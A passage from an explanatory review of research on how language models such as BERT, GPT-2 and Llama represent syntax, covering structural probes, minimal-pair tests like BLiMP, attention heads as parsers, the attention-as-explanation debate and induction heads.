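Diego-Simón and colleagues examined other possible shortcuts. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using English web text annotated with dependency trees. The probes were less accurate when the linked words were further apart in the sentence and when the link was deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, they were about as accurate as a baseline that used the hidden states without a trained map. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were from their context.

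This last result is compatible with the result of the test that used invented words. "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is a very unlikely sentence, but all its words are familiar. A probe could work on unlikely combinations of known words and still fail on unknown ones.

Distance and depth often go together in natural text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. They added adverbs between the subject and verb of simple sentences such as "The mouse moves". At a distance of only three words, accuracy on the subject–verb link had fallen by 40 percentage points. In sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes found the most deeply embedded link, between the adjacent words "fox" and "protects", more often than the outer ones.

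Even a single extra noun could cause the probes to make errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and for sentences of this kind wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more common if the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or if the verb had the wrong form. They were somewhat less common with BERT-large than with the decoders. Hewitt's blog post had shown four sentences in which BERT-large kept the subject close to the verb despite intervening nouns, but such examples are evidently weak evidence that the probe is reliable in general.

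These errors may not all come from the language models. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to prefer short links. The models may also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can extract. Still, the probes recovered far more links than either raw hidden states or a baseline that used only word order.

### Some relations are easier to recover than others

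An overall UUAS can hide large differences between types of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) reports a separate score for each of 42 types in the Penn Treebank. In BERT-base, scores were highest for fixed multiword expressions and for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold". They were lowest for links between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Objects scored higher than subjects. A type's frequency did not explain its score.

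Two properties of a relation explained most of the differences. One was the distance between the linked words, described by its average and spread on a logarithmic scale. The other was the diversity of the heads, the words on which the others depend. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

*p*(*x*) is the share of a relation's links that have the word *x* as their head, and *Z*ₓᵧ is the similarity of the words *x* and *y*, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has only two heads, each with a share of one half. If their similarity is 0, *H* is 1 bit. If it is 0.5, *H* falls to −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.42 bits. If it is 1, meaning the words are interchangeable, *H* is 0.

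A regression on distance and head diversity accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between relations. Each additional bit of head diversity lowered the score by about 8 points with the other factors held constant. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect. The results were similar for four other models, including ModernBERT and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder.

If BERT represented each relation in a fully abstract way, the variety of words that take part in it should not matter, so Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect of that variety as a measure of how far the representation falls short of abstraction. They also tested a model pretrained on sentences with scrambled word order. Some of the highest-scoring relations scored lower in this model, perhaps because models normally identify them from familiar sequences of words. The researchers trained only one probe at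 each point in a network, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

In Coenen's measurements of BERT-large, multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries had some of the longest links and adverbial clauses had some of the shortest, the reverse of what their scores in BERT-base might suggest. A long link can still be the right choice if all the alternatives are longer, because a spanning tree depends only on which words are closer than others.

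### How the tree builds up over the layers

Hewitt and Manning's probe worked best on layers near the middle of each network, but this does not show which parts of the tree appear first. *Derivational Probing* combined the structural probe with the expected layer, a measure from Tenney's pipeline study, and calculated that measure separately for different parts of the tree in 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia.

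In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between "a" and "stir" is inside a phrase, while "caused" connects the subject and object phrases. In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases like "a major stir" appeared in lower layers and the main verb's links appeared in higher ones. In GPT-2, both appeared at about the same depth. Distance may partly explain the order in BERT, since links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the main verb. Vigneaux and colleagues found that links between distant words were easier to recover from deeper layers.

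*Derivational Probing* also compared this order with errors in subject–verb agreement. When BERT-base preferred the wrong verb form, the main verb's links tended to appear too early, whereas in BERT-large they tended to appear too late. But the models made only 16 and 17 such errors, respectively, in 1,000 pairs of sentences, too few to establish that timing caused them.

### Distinctions that dependency trees do not mark

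A dependency tree is only one description of a sentence, and it leaves out distinctions that other theories of grammar make. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested whether models represent such distinctions too. They trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions:

| Question | Links between pronoun and last verb | Words apart | Probe distance |
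|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | 2 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | shorter |

The tree distance is the same in all three, so a probe that recovered only this distance would show no difference. But in most layers of each of the 13 decoders, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, the probe's distance was longer than the baseline for "him to eat" and shorter for "he ate". The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a baseline of 2 to 3.

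The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one. Chen and Chin base their proposed explanation on Noam Chomsky's theory that the grammar completes a sentence in sections called phases. They add the assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors. In their analysis, a phase boundary separates the pronoun from the verb in both "him to eat" and "he ate", but "he ate" is also a complete phase that contains both words. The theory does not determine which of these effects should be stronger, so the explanation partly depends on already knowing the result.

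The shorter distance could also have a simpler explanation, since only "he ate" pairs a subject form with a tensed verb. To rule this out, Chen and Chin used activation patching. They left the question unchanged and replaced only the hidden state of its main verb, such as "expect", with that of a verb such as "think" from another question. They also did the reverse. Each time, they measured the distance from the pronoun to the last verb and from "what" to the pronoun, which the theory predicts should change in opposite directions. In 8 of the 13 models, both distances changed as predicted in both tests. This is good evidence that the main verb affects the geometry of the clause after it, but the exceptions have no clear explanation. The experiment also did not test whether the models' word predictions depend on this geometry.

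### What 147 probing studies add up to

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 studies that used probes of any kind to look for syntax in transformers, and 85 per cent reported success. In the 56 studies that compared locations within the model, the middle layers most often had the highest scores, as in Hewitt and Manning's experiment. Graichen and colleagues warn that the success rate may be inflated, because researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones. A study counted as a success if it recovered some syntactic information, which is a much weaker result than recovering whole trees.

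The review also found that the field concentrates heavily on English and BERT. Of all its articles, including those without probes, 91 per cent tested English, and 69 per cent tested no other language. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the individual results, or 58 per cent with its variants. The review does not include articles after July 2025, so it does not cover the newest tests on decoders.

In the review, probing success hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, but models' accuracy on grammatical tests varied considerably. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as a further sign that probing success does not reliably measure how well a model represents syntax or whether the model uses it.

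## Whether the model's predictions follow grammar

Researchers can also test a model's grammar without looking inside it, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair. The sentences differ as little as possible, often in one word, and only one is grammatical. This test requires no trained probe, but it does not show how the model computes those probabilities.

### Agreement across distracting nouns

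*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) set the pattern for later studies with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linzen and his colleagues call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. A network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get such sentences wrong.

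Ordinary sentences are too easy to show whether a model follows grammar. In Wikipedia text, a baseline network that saw only the nouns before the verb still chose the right verb form about 95 per cent of the time. An LSTM trained specifically to choose between singular and plural erred on 0.83 per cent of all sentences, but on 17.6 per cent of those with four attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number). An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a far larger Google model erred on 28.5 per cent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

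According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on word prediction handled agreement well in four languages. Rarer constructions, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", were still difficult.

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted the tests to BERT by masking the verb and comparing the scores of its two forms at that position. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with results for LSTMs and people from the earlier studies:

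| Test sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 97 | 97 | – | – |
| Wikipedia, four attractors | 97 | 96 | – | – |
| Nonsense sentences | 83 | 80 | 74 | – |
| Phrase between subject and verb ("to the cabinet") | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Clause between subject and verb ("that the parents love") | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Verb inside a reported statement | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |

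The nonsense sentences replace the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type, so the model cannot use meaning to choose the verb form. Goldberg had expected BERT to do badly because the transformer represents word order only through its position vectors. BERT's results are only loosely comparable with those of LSTMs, because BERT had more training data and could see the words after the verb. Those words sometimes show whether the verb should be singular or plural, so Goldberg left out the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences with "is" or "are".

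BERT's choices here look better than the trees that Diego-Simón and colleagues extracted with probes, which often linked the verb to both nouns in such sentences. Bacon and Regier's *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the behavioural test to more languages and other kinds of agreement. BERT again did well, although its accuracy fell slightly as distance and the number of distracting nouns increased.

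### Scoring a whole sentence with a masked model

Masking one word works only if the sentences differ in that word alone. A decoder can score any sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its words from left to right, but BERT does not define such a probability. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) instead:

$$\text{PLL}(W)=\sum_{t=1}^{|W|}\log P(w_t\mid W_{\setminus t})$$

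*W* is the sentence, |*W*| is its number of tokens, and *W*∖ₜ is the sentence with only token *wₜ* masked. The model therefore processes one copy of the sentence for each token.

In the phrase "San Francisco", RoBERTa-large gives "San" a probability of 99.4 per cent given "Francisco", and "Francisco" 37 per cent given "San". The pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.006 and −1.000, which is −1.006. GPT-2 predicts "San" without any context, which contributes −7.749 to its total of −8.693. PLL therefore measures how well the words fit together more than how often they occur.

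For a minimal pair, the model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives the example "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". If BERT scored them −0.8 and −6.0, respectively, it would be right.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the method inflates the scores of rare words that are split into pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and any two of these pieces make the third easy to guess. When scoring a piece, Kauf and Ivanova also mask the later pieces of the same word. This raised the accuracy of four BERT and RoBERTa models on BLiMP, the main collection of minimal pairs, by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

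### Sixty-seven kinds of minimal pair

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests 67 grammatical contrasts, called paradigms, which belong to 12 broader phenomena. It uses templates to generate 1,000 sentence pairs for each paradigm. On a sample of pairs, the majority of 20 people agreed with the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time, and individuals did so 88.6 per cent of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent, and a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2. Using PLL, Salazar and colleagues obtained 84.2 for BERT-base, 84.8 for BERT-large and 86.5 for RoBERTa-large.

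The table gives five of the phenomena, with accuracy in per cent and individual agreement for people:

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | BERT-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3 | 97.6 | 92.2 |
| These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 83.4 | 88.1 |
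| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 77.0 | 84.9 |
| No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 72.8 | 86.6 |

BERT matches people on agreement but not on the last three contrasts. The third involves negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that usually need a negation or similar expression nearby. The fourth involves islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of.

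Salazar and colleagues attribute part of GPT-2's lower scores to its processing text from left to right. GPT-2 rated "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs" as less likely than the same sentence with "has", which agrees with the singular name just before the verb. BERT, which could also use the words after the verb, rated the version with "have" as more likely.

The templates make BLiMP well controlled but artificial. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its sentences for varying little in structure and often having implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that BLiMP contains odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so grammar still explains the difference in probability.

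### Negation and shuffled words

A model can learn where a negation fits in a sentence without learning how it changes the meaning. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger tested BERT on materials adapted from psycholinguistic experiments that had already measured people's reactions to sentence endings. One set contrasts sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT favoured "bird" over "tree" in both, although "bird" makes the second sentence false.

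BERT did better on other tests. It was good at naming the category a noun belongs to. It was also sensitive to who did what to whom, though less than people are, as in the difference between "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". Ettinger warns that the test sets are small. The negation test also requires true sentences, while BERT learned to predict likely ones, and people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. Still, a model that used the meaning of "not" should at least have made "bird" less likely than "tree".

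Other evidence suggests that BERT may not need grammar to do well on standard tasks. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa models on sentences with their words in random order. After fine-tuning on normal text, these models were still highly accurate on many tasks, including some thought to require word order. They also did surprisingly well on some syntactic probes. High scores on such tasks and probes are therefore weak evidence that a model learned grammar in pretraining, since it could achieve much of the same performance by knowing which words occur together.

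Abdou and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022) that models trained on shuffled text still had some information about word order. The earlier work had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a word such as "flightless" stayed together in the right order. Some information survived even when the pieces themselves were shuffled, because sentence length is related to which words a sentence contains. Abdou and colleagues also identified language tasks that require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn from fine-tuning alone.

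### Do better trees mean better grammar?

If probes measure grammatical knowledge, models whose syntax trees the probes recover more accurately should do better on minimal pairs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. The models were 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. They included RoBERTa but not BERT.

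The researchers trained three syntax probes on the Penn Treebank. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that rotates the vectors and then rescales each coordinate. The third identified the word that each word depends on, so it also recovered the direction of the links. The researchers then applied each model's best probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared the probe's score with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs.

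A correlation could still be misleading, because a model with generally better hidden states might do well on both measures. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, to keep grammar out of the task. The regression with both probes was

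$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\varepsilon$$

where *y* is a model's BLiMP accuracy, *x*₁ its syntax probe score, *x*₂ its control probe score and *ε* the error. A simpler version left out the control. If trees matter, *β*₁ should be clearly positive in both.

It was not. These are the results of the simpler regression:

| Syntax probe | *β*₁, all of BLiMP | *p* | *β*₁, subject–verb agreement |
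|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | −0.108 |
| Rotated and scaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | −0.119 |
| Word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.205 |

According to the first row, a model whose probe recovers 10 more links in every 100 would score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and this difference could be due to chance. None of the results for subject–verb agreement was significant, although a tree should be most useful there.

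Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 phenomena separately and found a significant result for only one, agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Two of the three probes predicted the model's accuracy on it, even with the control included. But the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken", which should have nothing to do with distances between GloVe vectors. The researchers therefore suspect that the positive result is spurious too.

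They also checked individual sentences in four difficult paradigms to see whether the structural probe found the one link that should decide the answer, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the four, for most models, whether the probe found this link matched whether the model answered correctly only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Only 8 of the 67 paradigms had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

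This is strong evidence against using tree recovery to rank models by their grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about whether models use trees. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The probes may also extract syntax better from some models than from others because of how each model encodes it. The study did not change any hidden states, so it does not conflict with the erasure and patching experiments in which altering grammatical information changed a model's predictions.

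### A direction for grammaticality

Minimal pairs have a weakness of their own, because probability depends on word frequency and plausibility as well as on grammar. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for the distinction in the hidden states of 25 decoders with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence and computed

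$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

where each *μ* is the average hidden state of one class. After centring the data, they classified a sentence with hidden state *x* as grammatical if *θ*ᵀ*x* was above zero.

They computed this direction from example sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then applied it to BLiMP. It separated the two classes in 13 per cent of the paradigms for the smallest model and in 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The direction counted as separating the classes if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points, which did not require high accuracy. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes averaged only 66.6 per cent accuracy.

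Several checks support the view that the direction reflects grammar. It worked from the point where a sentence became ungrammatical, but not on the token just before. When Li and Kim computed it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have ruined a probe that only detected probability, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. On sentences with implausible meanings, accuracy fell by about 1 point on average. Directions computed from English also transferred to other languages, with little loss in Llama models but much more in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

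For the smallest models, comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair identified the grammatical one more often than using this direction did, but for some of the largest models, using the direction was more accurate. Some grammatical information therefore seems not to reach the output probabilities. But the experiments only measured the hidden states and did not test whether the models use this direction.

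### Syntax that does not reach the answer

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied a case in which a model's answers lag behind its hidden states. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, although "Mary" is closer to the verb. They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, and measured whether seven models identified the right person in three ways: from the model's answers, from the output step applied to earlier layers (the logit lens), and from a linear probe. Guessing would be right half the time:

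| Model | Answers | Output step, best layer | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |

The gap was largest for verbs like "promise". Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase for 95.8 per cent of the "told" items but only 58.3 per cent of the "promised" items, while the probe was perfect on both. The model's answers seem to favour the nearest noun even when its hidden states contain the right one.

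The probe has an advantage in this comparison because its score comes from the best of many layers and combinations of tokens. It could also succeed by recognising the verb "promise". When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the probes' training data, only the probe on the 14-billion-parameter model still worked well for this type of sentence, so the result is convincing for one model and a small set of sentences. Shifting hidden states along the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. Activation patching at a later layer improved the answers of an instruction-tuned model, so the probe had not found the form in which the model uses the information.

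### Minimal pairs and negation in newer models

Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 articles published up to July 2025. The best model matched or exceeded people in 7 of 11 categories. Median accuracy was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement, but below 75 per cent for negative polarity items, quantifiers, islands and several other phenomena that involve meaning as well as form. Larger models and those trained on more data generally did better, and models that did well on one phenomenon tended to do well on the others.

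Negation was also a weak point outside BLiMP. In 1,557 accuracy results covering 113 languages, models scored below average on negation and polarity items, even after the review accounted for model type and the resources available for each language. But this category combines the meaning of "not" with the placement of words like "ever", so the result does not directly update Ettinger's test. The evidence also comes disproportionately from older models. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, scored highest among the models with complete BLiMP results. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest current models understand negation.

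## What individual attention heads do

To choose "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model must bring information about "keys" to the verb's position. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens, so their attention weights are an obvious place to look for grammar. Researchers soon found heads in BERT that link particular kinds of words, such as verbs and their objects. They had more difficulty establishing whether the model's output depends on these heads.

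### Using a head as a parser

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. For example, if a head gives "sold" a weight of 0.6, "her" 0.3 and "Maria" 0.1 for the word "car" in "Maria sold her car", its prediction is "sold". This is correct because "car" is the object of "sold".

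They compared these predictions with the dependency trees of the Penn Treebank, testing each head in both directions (from a word to the one it depends on, and the reverse). Position alone is often a good guide in English, so the baseline picks the word at a fixed distance, whichever works best for the relation. For objects, the best rule is to pick the word two places to the left, which is correct for "car" but for only 40 per cent of objects overall.

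| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "car" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "car" and "sold" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "sold" | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | "her" and "car" | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | "neighbour" and "to" | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun in a compound | "stock" and "market" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
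| Subject | "Maria" and "sold" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Head 8-10 is the tenth head in layer 8. Some of these heads are far better than the baseline, but the one for compounds barely improves on it, and no single head does well across all relations combined. The heads don't always follow the treebank's conventions. In "Maria's car", for example, head 7-6 links "car" to the "'s", while the treebank links it to "Maria". Clark and colleagues counted the head's choice as correct.

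In a test of coreference, head 5-4 attended most to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65 per cent of cases. Picking the nearest mention was right 27 per cent of the time, picking the nearest mention with the same main word 52 per cent, and a system of hand-written rules 69 per cent.

To measure what the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all their attention weights:

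$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144}\left(w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)\right)$$

Here *p*(*i* | *j*) is the probability that word *j* depends on word *i*, and *α*ᵏᵢⱼ is the attention weight from *i* to *j* in head *k*. The probe learns only the 288 numbers *w* and *u*. It found the word that *j* depends on 61 per cent of the time. A second version set the weights according to the GloVe vectors of the two words, so that it could give head 8-11 more weight for a pair such as "the" and "car", and reached 77 per cent. A small network given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, reached 58 per cent. With attention from a BERT whose layers were untrained, the second probe reached only 30 per cent.

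Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention contains nearly as much syntactic information as its hidden states. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered about 80 per cent of the syntactic links between words from the hidden states, but the comparison is rough because the probe used a single layer and ignored the direction of the links.

### No head with a complete tree

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each, and found similarly specialised heads. BERT-large's best head for objects scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 40.5 for the fixed-distance rule and 12.9 for the best head in an untrained network. For adjectives, the best head beat the fixed-distance rule by only about 5 points.

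They then tested whether any single head captures the syntax of a whole sentence. From each head, they extracted the tree with the largest total attention between linked words. The best heads did only slightly better than a rule that links every word to the next, even though the researchers gave their method the correct root word in advance. Hewitt and Manning got much better trees from hidden states, which combine the output of many heads.

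### Five patterns of attention

Most heads have no obvious grammatical role. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted the grids of attention weights in fine-tuned versions of BERT-base into five patterns:

- **Vertical:** most tokens attend to the special tokens CLS and SEP.
- **Diagonal:** each token attends to the one before or after it.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
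- **Block:** tokens attend to their own sentence when the input has two.
- **Heterogeneous:** the pattern varies with the input.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 grids of attention weights by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Only the heterogeneous pattern seemed likely to reflect linguistic structure. Its share ranged from 32 per cent on a paraphrase task to 61 per cent on pairs of questions from the website Quora. They treat these figures as an upper bound, since a pattern can vary for reasons unrelated to language. The bound is not strict, however, because the heads they proposed as candidates for linking verbs to subjects had diagonal patterns, as related words in English are often neighbours.

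Kovaleva and colleagues searched 473 short sentences for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, requiring the two to be at least two tokens apart to exclude links between adjacent words. Two heads stood out. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attended strongly from "agitated" to "he". When the researchers made each head spread its attention equally over all tokens, accuracy did not drop on any of the tasks they tested, so the fine-tuned models evidently did not need these heads.

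### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers also disputed the common practice of using heatmaps to present the most attended words as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which averages the hidden states of all the words before the final classification.

One network classified a film review as negative and put much of its attention weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and, with the rest of the network unchanged, produced the same output. They found such alternatives for many examples, and randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output little. The weights also correlated only weakly with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. On film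 reviews the rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem lies in the hidden states. In a recurrent network, the vector for "waste" also contains information from other words, so a high attention weight on it does not isolate the effect of "waste". The same is true of BERT above its first layer.

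Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network's attention weights depend on parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

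They first fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news-classification tasks this hardly changed the scores, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything. On the others, they trained a rival network to copy the original's predictions while using different attention:

$$\text{loss}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the two networks' predictions, the second measures the difference between their attention weights, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Some networks made similar predictions with different attention weights, but on most tasks those weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's alternatives without changing the predictions.

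Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of attention weights to a simple classifier that processed every word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital notes | Long film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
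| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights were the most useful on these three tasks. On a fourth, classifying types of anaemia, the rival's weights were just as good.

The two results are compatible. Trained attention contains information about which words matter, but a heatmap alone cannot show that the highlighted words caused a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the second point and distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods, such as gradients, for finding which input words were important, because researchers designed them for that purpose.

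Neither side tested transformers. Clark and colleagues replied that they were studying what BERT had learned rather than why it made a particular prediction. This answers the objection to heatmaps but does not show whether the model uses its syntactic heads.

### Redirecting the heads that find subjects

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this in the smallest standard GPT-2, where earlier work had identified four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the subject, "flower", and "made" fits the other noun, "bed". They measured GPT-2's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The flower is" and 0 matches its preference after "The bed is".

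The average was 0.94, and it fell to 0.72 when Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. If GPT-2 depended on these heads to identify the subject, the average should have fallen below 0.5. Redirecting these heads did not affect the two chosen words significantly more than redirecting four random heads, though it did have a significantly larger effect on the whole distribution of next words. Information about the subject must therefore also reach the prediction by other routes.

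Evidence for the role of individual heads is stronger in translation. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that activation patching on single heads could change the sentence structure of a translation in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. In mGPT, the effect was spread over more heads.

### Syntactic attention during training

Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject heads may have mattered more during training than they do in the finished model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* had already studied the role of syntactic attention in BERT's training. The researchers trained BERT-base from scratch with three random seeds and regularly used Clark's method to score its heads as parsers. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in prediction error, and accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

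To test whether one caused the other, they added a term to the training objective:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_i\;\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

*L*ₘₗₘ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, *D*(*xᵢ*) is the set of words that depend on *xᵢ*, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive *λ* penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

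| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy. This is better evidence than Clark's accuracies that syntactic attention contributes to grammatical ability, but it does not show that BERT needs a dedicated head for each relation, because the penalty applied to strong attention between linked words in any head. Rewarding such attention did not improve grammar and made word prediction much worse. A brief penalty early in training helped slightly, but the benefit disappeared with longer training. The researchers think the penalty helped because holding back syntactic attention made it easier for BERT to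 learn a competing strategy that relies less on nearby words.

### Two heads in sequence

Clark and colleagues had also found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token. This seems a trivial thing to do, but in decoders such heads turned out to be the first half of a circuit for repeating text. The second half is an induction head, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Take the random sequence "cup seven green door cup", where the next word should be "seven" if the sequence repeats:

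1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about "cup" into the hidden state of "seven".
2. In a later layer, the query of an induction head at the second "cup" matches the key of a token that came after an earlier "cup". The head therefore attends to "seven".
3. The head copies "seven" to the current position and raises its probability as the next word.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two attention layers because "seven" and the second "cup" initially share no information.

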